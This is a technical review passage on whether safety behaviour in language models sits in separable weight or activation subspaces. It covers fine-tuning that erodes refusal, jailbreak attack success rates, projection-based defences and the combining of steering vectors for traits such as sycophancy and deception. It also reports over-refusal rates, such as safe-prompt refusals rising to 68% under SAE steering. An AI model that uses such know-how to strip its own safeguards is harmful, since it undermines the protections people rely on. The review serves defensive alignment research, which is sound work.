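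In the smaller Qwen models, general knowledge scores changed by no more than about a point, and the models refused at most 6% of harmless prompts. General damage or blanket refusal is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

### Mode subspace overlap

Safety might still occupy directions outside the candidate subspace. To look for them, Ponkshe and colleagues compared whole updates using a measure called mode subspace overlap (MSO). For each update, they kept the fewest singular vectors whose squared singular values made up a chosen share of the total. If the columns of Q and R are the vectors kept from two updates, k and m in number, then

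MSO = (sum of the squared entries of QᵀR) / min(k, m)

The result is 0 if the subspaces are orthogonal and 1 if one contains the other. For random subspaces in d dimensions, the expected value is max(k, m)/d.

Suppose an update has singular values 3, 2 and 1. Their squares are 9, 4 and 1, so the first two vectors account for 93% of the total, and a threshold of 90% keeps both. Suppose these are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a second update's vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.71, 0.71). The four dot products between the two sets are 1, 0, 0 and 0.71, their squares sum to about 1.5, and the MSO is 0.75. This is barely above chance, because two random planes in three dimensions have an expected overlap of 0.67. In 4,096 dimensions, the expected overlap would be about 0.0005.

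If a safety subspace existed, alignment training and harmful training should both change it, in opposite directions. MSO ignores sign, so it would count these opposite changes as overlap. All pairs of updates overlapped more than chance, but the overlap between the alignment and harmful updates was not the largest in any layer of any model. In the aligned models, the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. Ponkshe and colleagues also fine-tuned base models on safe answers alone, and in those models the useful and safety updates overlapped most.

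The amount of training may have affected this ranking. Under the paper's settings, 4,000 harmful examples give about 125 training steps, compared with 625 for the maths data. MSO can also understate the importance of a small overlap. If two 500-dimensional subspaces share five directions and are otherwise orthogonal, their MSO is only 0.01, even if those five directions control refusal.

### Overlapping activations can still be separable

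In the last experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the models' activations on 5,000 maths prompts and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful datasets. They recorded the activation at the last generated token and calculated the MSO between the sets. Maths and harmful prompts overlapped more than expected by chance. The two harmful sets sometimes overlapped no more with each other than with the maths prompts, which is evidence against a separate region for harmful prompts. The pattern also held at earlier tokens.

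This result is consistent with the evidence that a single direction can control refusal. Suppose activations for harmful prompts cluster around (10, 1) and those for harmless prompts around (10, −1). The main direction of each group lies almost along the first axis, and the overlap between the two is 0.96. Yet the sign of the second coordinate separates the groups perfectly, and a difference in means would find that second axis. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), a study of models that detect harmful content, addresses this problem by amplifying the difference between the harmful and harmless averages before applying SVD, so that this difference dominates the result.

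Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering works and say it demonstrates "local linear controllability", meaning that some directions at specific layers of a given model strongly affect refusal. They reject the stronger claim that a stable subspace encodes only safety, survives fine-tuning and can be edited without affecting useful skills. An earlier workshop version was titled *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*. The later title adds the word "Linearly", which makes it more accurate because the experiments test only linear subspaces.

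### Large weight changes and important ones

SVD ranks directions by how far the weights moved, which may have little to do with safety. Alignment training teaches a model to follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests. If learning to follow instructions moved the weights by 10 along one direction and learning to refuse moved them by 1 along another, SVD would rank the refusal direction lower. This could plausibly happen, since *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* reports that safety fine-tuning changes MLP weights only minimally.

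The models trained only on safe answers were meant to avoid this problem, but they were not very safe. In Llama 2 7B, this training lowered the harm score from 4.27 to 3.54, whereas Meta's chat version scores 1.74. Because the update improved safety so little, it is poorly suited to finding a safety subspace. However, Ponkshe and colleagues found the same patterns in a Llama 3.2 1B model trained on preferences between safe and unsafe answers.

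Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, obtained more encouraging results from the same kind of subspace. They trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on 65,600 preference pairs, after which it answered none of the harmful requests in their test. Keeping only the top six directions of each matrix's update preserved this safety to within one percentage point. They then strengthened those directions before any further training:

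W_LoX = W₀ + Δ_A + 1.25·PΔ_A

The table shows the attack success rate after later fine-tuning on different data.

| Later training data | Without strengthening | With strengthening |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 11% | 0% |
| Dolly, general instructions | 52% | 7% |
| Alpaca, general instructions | 32% | 9% |
| Examples of absolute obedience | 84.3% | 42.3% |
| Harmful answers | 63% | 9% |

The model still learned maths almost as well, reaching 36.5% accuracy instead of 37.1%. Strengthening all the directions worked less well than strengthening a few. The method was less reliable in other models. When the original safety training used only 22,500 pairs, strengthening raised the obedience attack's success rate from 69% to 81%. In a Mistral model, the method lowered attack success after Alpaca training only from 69% to 66%.

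These results show that safety can be concentrated in a few directions, but not that those directions serve only safety. Perin and colleagues varied the number of top directions but did not strengthen random ones, and they did not test whether the same six also carried helpfulness. In Meta's chat model, by contrast, when Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the top 1% of directions, about 40 per matrix, the harmful update produced 4% of its usual increase in harm. A likely reason is that Meta's training taught many things besides safety, so its largest weight changes were less specific to safety.

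### Looking in gradients and curvature

Newer work often looks for safety in gradients instead of completed weight changes. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) computed the gradient of a single example in which the model refuses to explain how to bypass security checks. In four models, 20 directions per matrix contained 86–95% of the gradient's squared size. Some of this concentration is automatic. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of one rank-1 term per token, so a short example can produce only a few directions.

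The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on a database task mixed with 100 harmful examples, which raised its attack success rate to 96.7%. Training it on the single refusal then reduced the rate to zero, while the task score fell only from 97.3 to 97.1. Safety can therefore change without a similar change in usefulness. However, the main evaluation did not include borderline harmless prompts, so it may have missed an increase in unnecessary refusals.

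*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that gradients for useful tasks cover a broader space than safety gradients and often point against them. The paper proposes a defence that removes only the conflicting part, and reports nearly full recovery of safety with no loss on the task. Gradients can conflict only if they share directions, so the result supports the entanglement Ponkshe and colleagues describe, but it also suggests that developers can work around it.

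Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, rank directions by how much a small weight change along them alters the model's safe answers. For a small change Δθ, the loss of safety is approximately

½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures this sensitivity. Moving 10 units along a direction with sensitivity 0.01 costs 0.5, whereas moving 1 unit along a direction with sensitivity 4 costs 2. The smaller change does more damage, and a ranking by size would miss it.

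They used this idea to score how strongly different fine-tuning updates affected sensitive directions. When training changed all the weights, the score mostly separated datasets that damaged safety from those that did little harm, but it did not work well for LoRA. They estimated F from safe answers alone, so the directions it identifies could be just as important for maths as for safety.

Springer and colleagues argue that defences with a fixed safety subspace will fail, because training that starts orthogonal to the subspace can curve into it. Under their assumptions, early in training, movement into the subspace grows at least as fast as the square of training time, and the damage as the fourth power. They did not measure the curvature that drives this effect, because that would have taken too much computation. The argument is also weaker against a defence that projects every training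 step, because the weights then never move into the protected subspace. Such a defence would fail only if the sensitive directions changed during training.

### Comparing defences that use projection

Published defences differ in which part of an update they treat as safe. *Safe LoRA* (2024) projects fine-tuned weights onto a subspace built from the difference between aligned and base weights. SaLoRA instead restricts training to directions orthogonal to existing safety features. *CSULoRA* (2026) keeps the part of the update inside an estimated alignment subspace and gradually shrinks the rest. The methods construct their subspaces differently, so they do not strictly contradict one another. They may also work partly by making the update smaller. Ponkshe and colleagues found that even random projections reduced harm.

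To rule this out, researchers need to compare defences with each other and with a random projection of the same size, all at the same level of useful learning. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier studies for using seemingly arbitrary training settings and recommend setting a capability goal first.

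Some defences improve safety without the proportional loss of usefulness that Ponkshe and colleagues predict. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a safety-sensitive subspace with a null-space projection, which limits training to changes that don't affect the model's outputs on chosen inputs. With this method, Llama 2 7B Chat had a harmful score of 3.6% after maths training, compared with 14.4% for the best earlier method, and an accuracy of 28%, compared with 26%.

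Timing may explain much of the difference. Ponkshe and colleagues removed directions after training, which also deletes any useful skill the model had stored there. Under a constraint during training, the model can still learn the skill in other directions. The gradient projection guided by sparse autoencoders also applies its constraint during training.

Separability may also depend on how developers train a model to be safe. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compared safety updates with the main directions of the model's existing weights. The similarity was typically below 0.1 when training used LoRA and generally above 0.4 when it changed all the weights. The LoRA models also kept their general abilities. Later training could still alter a safety update that is orthogonal to the existing weights. To test this, researchers could fine-tune both kinds of model on the same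 new task and compare how much refusal each one loses.

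## Combining several corrections in one model

Most of the experiments so far changed one trait and measured the damage to others. For modular alignment, a developer would want to run corrections for refusal, sycophancy, hallucination and bias in the same model, and each would have to keep working while the others are on. Researchers have tested such combinations more often on personality and writing style than on safety traits.

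### The arithmetic of overlapping vectors

Let a and b be trait vectors of length 1 with a cosine of c. Adding αa + βb to an activation moves its two trait coordinates by

along a: α + βc

along b: αc + β

so each push spills into the other coordinate. Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, measured such cosines for conversational tones in Llama 3.2 3B. The cosine was −0.45 for "concise" and "expert", and 0.46 for "casual" and "empathetic". Suppose an engineer wants to move both coordinates by 4 and sets α and β to 4. The concise and expert coordinates move by only 2.2 each, while the casual and empathetic ones move by about 5.8.

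Solving the two equations together corrects this. For desired shifts s along a and t along b,

α = (s − ct) / (1 − c²)

β = (t − cs) / (1 − c²)

Both coefficients become 7.3 for the concise and expert pair, and 2.7 for the casual and empathetic pair. The calculation extends to any number of vectors, but the engineer has to know how far each coordinate should move, which usually takes trial and error to find out.

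Opposed vectors also need a longer push. The corrected push for concise and expert has a length of 7.6, compared with 5.7 if the two vectors were orthogonal. Changing one coordinate while holding a similar one fixed takes an even longer push. The directions for refusing hate speech and refusing help with crimes had a cosine of 0.92 in the eleven-category experiment, so moving one coordinate by 4 without changing the other would take a push of length 10.2.

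A common shortcut is to remove from b its component along a before adding both, as partial orthogonalisation does to protect refusal. This protects whichever trait the engineer puts first. With coefficients of 4, the concise coordinate moves by exactly 4, but the expert coordinate moves by only 1.4, less than with plain addition.

Setting the trait coordinates correctly at one layer does not guarantee the intended effect in later layers. Suppose a neuron in a later MLP computes max(0, x + y − 6), where x and y are the two trait coordinates and both start at zero. Raising either coordinate to 4 leaves the neuron's output at 0, but raising both to 4 makes it output 2. This happens even if the vectors are orthogonal. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) describes a related problem with vectors added at successive layers. Researchers derive each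 vector from unsteered activations, but a later vector acts on activations that earlier vectors have already shifted.

### One layer or several

The simplest way to combine vectors is to add them at one layer. *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots, 2024) reports that this mostly failed in Llama 2 7B. The five vectors targeted myopia (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later), wealth seeking, agreeableness, opposition to immigration and political sycophancy. Adding their sum or average substantially changed only myopia in the intended direction, and it generally made anti-immigration answers less common instead of more.

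Adding one vector at each of five successive layers worked better. Myopia and wealth seeking then changed about as much as when each was steered alone. Agreeableness and anti-immigration answers changed less, and unreliably. Sycophancy did not change, but its vector had also failed when used alone.

The large benefit of using separate layers is hard to explain, because by the last of the five layers the residual stream contains all five vectors either way. The difference may come more from the search for a good strength than from the separate layers. Van der Weij and colleagues tried 81 overall strengths for the separate layers, but only four weightings of the combined vector in each direction.

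A larger test found no clear advantage for separate layers. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, built vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as sarcasm, rhyme and bullet points. For each vector alone, they first chose the layer and strength that expressed the trait most while keeping average coherence at 75 or more out of 100. At those settings, single vectors averaged about 76 out of 100 for trait expression in Qwen 2.5 7B and 72 in Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the results of applying two at once.

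| Method | Qwen: change in expression | Qwen: coherence | Llama: change in expression | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second vector orthogonalised | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Separate layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average of tuned vectors | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average of unit vectors, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Average of unit vectors, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

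Every method lost at least 15 points per trait, and the methods that kept the text coherent tended to express the traits less. Subbiah and colleagues then combined up to four vectors on two practical tasks, writing emails and summaries. They report that expression fell as they added vectors, though not by a fixed amount per vector. With four, most methods produced neither the requested style nor its opposite. Poor transfer may explain part of this, because some vectors that worked on simple questions were weak on these tasks even when used alone.

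Some of the loss also comes from dilution, since averaging two vectors halves the strength of each, and averaging four cuts it to a quarter. With unit vectors, coherence rose as more were averaged, as expected if the steering was weakening. Subbiah and colleagues suggest raising the strength to compensate.

Dilution can't explain the losses with orthogonalised vectors or separate layers, because those methods keep each vector at roughly full strength. But the tuning had already taken each vector close to the strongest push the model could tolerate. Two perpendicular pushes of equal length are 41% longer together than one alone, and four are twice as long. If coherence limits the total length to L, each of n perpendicular vectors can have a length of only

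L / √n

or 71% of its original strength with two vectors and 50% with four. On this account, combining corrections has a cost even when the traits have nothing to do with each other. Replacing the second vector with a random one of the same length would show how much of the loss is of this kind.

### Pairs of personality traits

Some traits do combine well. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested all 171 pairs of 19 traits, including sycophancy, hallucination and evil, in Qwen3 8B. They called a trait a default if the unsteered model scored at least 70 out of 100 on it and steering added no more than 10 points. They counted a trait as lost if its score in a pair was more than 20 points below its best score when steered alone.

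| Pair | Both traits kept | One trait dominated | Both traits lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two defaults | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One default | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| No defaults | 35 | 45 | 40 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that destructive interference occurs only between traits that the model does not show by default. Among the 120 pairs in which neither trait was a default, only 29% kept both traits. The conclusion is somewhat expected, because the model can show a default trait even if that trait's steering vector does nothing.

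They applied both vectors at the highest strength they had tested and included no random vectors for comparison, so some of the 40 collapses may come from the size of the combined push. All the vectors also pushed the model toward their traits, whereas a safety correction would push it away from sycophancy or hallucination. Such corrections might combine more easily if the model's default behaviour is already close to what the developer wants.

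### Rotating instead of adding

If long pushes cause much of the damage, it should help to change an activation's direction without changing its length. ORBIT does this for several traits at once. It first finds a subspace containing all the trait directions. At each token, it calculates the activation's coordinate along each trait direction b and a gate,

g = max(0, −h·b)

which is zero if the activation already leans toward the trait. The sum of the trait directions, each multiplied by its gate, gives a target. ORBIT then turns the part of h inside the subspace to point at the target, keeps its length, and leaves the rest of h alone. For two orthogonal traits with coordinates of −3 and −1, the gates are 3 and 1, and the coordinates become 3 and 1. A small added push can follow if rotation alone has too little effect.

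Ghasemi and colleagues compared ORBIT with ordinary addition on five traits: deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy. The table gives the average improvement in the targeted traits, in points out of 10, when they steered toward one, two or three at once.

| Model | Addition: one / two / three traits | ORBIT: one / two / three traits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.3 / 0.7 / 0.4 | 2.6 / 2.3 / 1.8 |
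| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6 / 0.0 / 0.1 | 2.2 / 1.8 / 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.4 | 1.5 / 1.7 / 2.0 |

Addition lost at least half its effect by the third trait. ORBIT lost about a third in two models and gained in the other, so each extra trait doesn't have to cause a large loss. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the joint rotation, because ORBIT acts at every layer and addition acts at only a few. Ghasemi and colleagues think acting at every layer is why ORBIT works better on resistant traits such as deception.

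They also report a score that is positive only if every targeted trait improves, and ORBIT's stayed positive throughout. The size of the score is hard to interpret because with a single trait it should equal the average improvement, but in Llama 3.2 3B it was 4.36 and the average improvement was 2.6. Accuracy on six short tests of general ability mostly changed by less than 3 points, but the main evaluation did not measure refusal, and it involved raising traits that a developer would want to lower.

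### Steering that vanishes on chosen prompts

Another approach is to make each correction do nothing on prompts where it isn't needed. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the fixed steering vector with one calculated from the activation:

h′ = h + λMPh

The matrix P keeps only the component of h in the null space of the harmless activations, the set of directions in which those activations are zero. Sheng and colleagues then fit M so that MPh is close to the refusal direction r for harmful prompts.

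Suppose harmless activations are (3, 0) and (5, 0), and a harmful one is (4, 2). P keeps only the second coordinate, and M maps a value of 2 to r. The method then adds nothing to the harmless activations, r to the harmful one, and half of r to an activation at (4, 1). Conditional steering would add either all of r or nothing to that last activation. Real activations vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so Sheng and colleagues treat the directions of least variation as the null space, and harmless activations still shift slightly.

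The AlphaSteer paper tests its method against seven kinds of jailbreak. Each cell in the table gives the result without steering, with the refusal vector added to every prompt, and with AlphaSteer.

| Model | Attacks blocked | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | School maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% / 100% / 92% | 92% / 4% / 91% | 81% / 65% / 84% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21% / 100% / 97% | 97% / 72% / 96% | 96% / 1% / 95% |
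| Gemma 2 9B | 25% / 99% / 98% | 82% / 6% / 79% | 79% / 0% / 79% |

AlphaSteer kept nearly all of the fixed vector's protection while causing almost none of its damage. Sheng and colleagues did not measure truthfulness, sycophancy or bias, and the null space protects only the kinds of prompt in the harmless sample. A developer could expand the sample with prompts that test those traits, but each addition leaves fewer directions available to M.

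A model could use several null-space corrections without interference as long as each prompt needs only one. But when a user insists on a false stereotype, the model needs corrections for both sycophancy and bias. Both would then be added to the same activation, and their overlapping vectors would interfere again.

### Training each objective in its own directions

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OrthAlign*, apply a similar idea to training. They train a model to be harmless, then helpful, then truthful, and confine each later stage to directions the earlier training barely used. Singular value decomposition ranks the directions of the first weight update by size. If the columns of U are the weakest of these directions, the next stage replaces each gradient g with

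UUᵀg

A direction that mattered little after the first stage could matter more once further training strengthens it. To allow for this, one method temporarily raises the singular values of the weakest k directions to the average of the strongest ones and measures how much a safety score changes. It then picks the largest k that keeps the change within a chosen tolerance and frees those k directions for further training.

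The table compares this with ordinary training on preferred and rejected answers, using two alternative datasets for the helpfulness and truthfulness stages. Each cell gives the share of AdvBench requests handled harmlessly, how often a judge preferred the model's answers for helpfulness, and the TruthfulQA score.

| Model and later data | Before | Ordinary training | OrthAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
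| Llama 3, UltraFeedback | 47 / 50 / 53 | 53 / 71 / 67 | 87 / 72 / 67 |
| Llama 3, HelpSteer2 | 47 / 50 / 53 | 52 / 73 / 67 | 91 / 69 / 68 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 20 / 27 / 43 | 27 / 73 / 67 | 78 / 76 / 65 |
| Mistral 7B, HelpSteer2 | 20 / 27 / 43 | 39 / 73 / 66 | 88 / 67 / 65 |

Harmlessness was 35 to 51 points higher than after ordinary training, and truthfulness was about the same. Helpfulness was 4 to 6 points lower on HelpSteer2 but no lower on UltraFeedback. Freeing more directions for later training reduced harmlessness from 93.8% with 12 free directions to 81.3% with 26, while helpfulness hardly changed beyond 14.

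These results are compatible with Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that useful and harmful training overlap, because OrthAlign applies its constraint during training. But the main comparison doesn't include a random subspace of the same size, so it doesn't show that the choice of directions matters. Lin and colleagues didn't test sycophancy, social bias or over-refusal, and they measured harmlessness only on AdvBench's plain requests.

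Their proof that orthogonal updates preserve safety has a gap. It approximates the change in a safety score by a slope term, which orthogonality removes, and a curvature term,

½ ΔθᵀHΔθ

It then assumes that H never makes the curvature term negative. Under that assumption, an orthogonal update could not lower safety, so the bound in the proof limits only how much safety can rise. But a model already trained to be safe should be near a peak of the safety score, where the curvature term is negative. With the sign reversed, the same argument would limit how much safety could fall, but only for small updates.

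### Sparse autoencoder features as parts

Sparse autoencoder features might make cleaner components for modular alignment than difference-in-means directions if each feature had one meaning. In an early test with discouraging results, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) chose a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, and fixed its activation at a high value (*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*).

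Steering raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 58% to 96% on one benchmark, but it also raised refusals of safe prompts from 6% to 68%. Accuracy fell from 69% to 36% on MMLU and from 83% to 36% on school maths problems. The wrong answers were not refusals. On MMLU, the steered model picked option C far more often than any other.

The damage may have little to do with refusal. When O'Brien and colleagues amplified a feature for Western philosophy instead of one for refusal, accuracy fell by a similar amount or more. Holding any feature at a high value on every token may change the activations too much. The team also used a fairly small autoencoder and found its candidate features from a single refusal, so other features might do less damage.

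A feature can control one safety trait without improving another. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) injected a sycophancy feature into three Qwen 3.5 models during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards, a method similar to preventative steering. The models became less sycophantic, but their refusal of direct harmful requests did not consistently improve, and injecting random directions sometimes improved it as much or more. Ordinary fine-tuning against sycophancy weakened refusal when users pressed for compliance, and injecting the feature partly restored it in some models.

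*Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, 2026) tested whether a steering vector for a concept is mostly a sum of features for that concept, as it should be if features were the true parts of a model's behaviour. The tests covered 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B, using four steering methods at five layers. The matching feature appeared among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, which was not significantly above chance. Vectors calculated directly from activations aligned with some features, but these mostly represented formatting and syntax. Vectors trained by gradient descent changed behaviour most but were nearly orthogonal to the features for their concepts.

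This is a serious problem for predicting what steering vectors will do from their autoencoder features, but it is weaker evidence that the vectors fail to represent their intended concepts. Autoencoders learn to reconstruct whole activations, whereas a steering vector is usually a difference between activations. Feature strengths also can't be negative, so an autoencoder can't directly represent a vector that reduces a feature. The problem could be in the vectors, the autoencoder, or the match between them.

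### Predicting side effects before steering

Even imperfect features would be useful if a developer could tell in advance which ones have few side effects. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict this for 300 features in each of four models, from the 70-million-parameter Pythia to Llama 3.1 8B. One measure was stability, or how consistently a feature pushes the model's output in the same direction across different texts. The other was collateral spread, the number of later features that move by more than a small threshold, relative to the size of the effect on the output.

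The reasoning behind the predictions is a linear approximation. If φ is the strength of a later feature, adding a small multiple α of a direction d changes it by about

α∇φ·d

where ∇φ is the direction in which φ rises fastest. A direction that resembles many others should therefore disturb more features. Duan used such overlap, along with how often features are active together and how strongly each one directly affects the next token.

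The predictions were moderately good. On held-out features, the predicted and measured numbers of later features disturbed had a rank correlation of 0.38 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.56 to 0.63 in the other models (1 would be a perfect ordering). In Llama, the features predicted to be cleanest had 26% less collateral spread on new texts than those predicted to be messiest, but were no more stable. In Pythia they were more stable but had no less spread, and in GPT-2 they had less spread and were more stable. The most useful predictor differed between models, so a developer would have to refit the method for each one.

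Duan did not measure any safety trait, and disturbing a feature may not change behaviour. For safety traits, the best comparable evidence is Li and colleagues' finding that a vector's cosine with the refusal direction predicts how steering with that vector changes attack success. Both studies steered one direction at a time. A linear approximation adds the effects of two corrections, so it would miss a neuron that responds only when both are active. A developer has to run the corrections together and repeat the safety tests to find such interactions.
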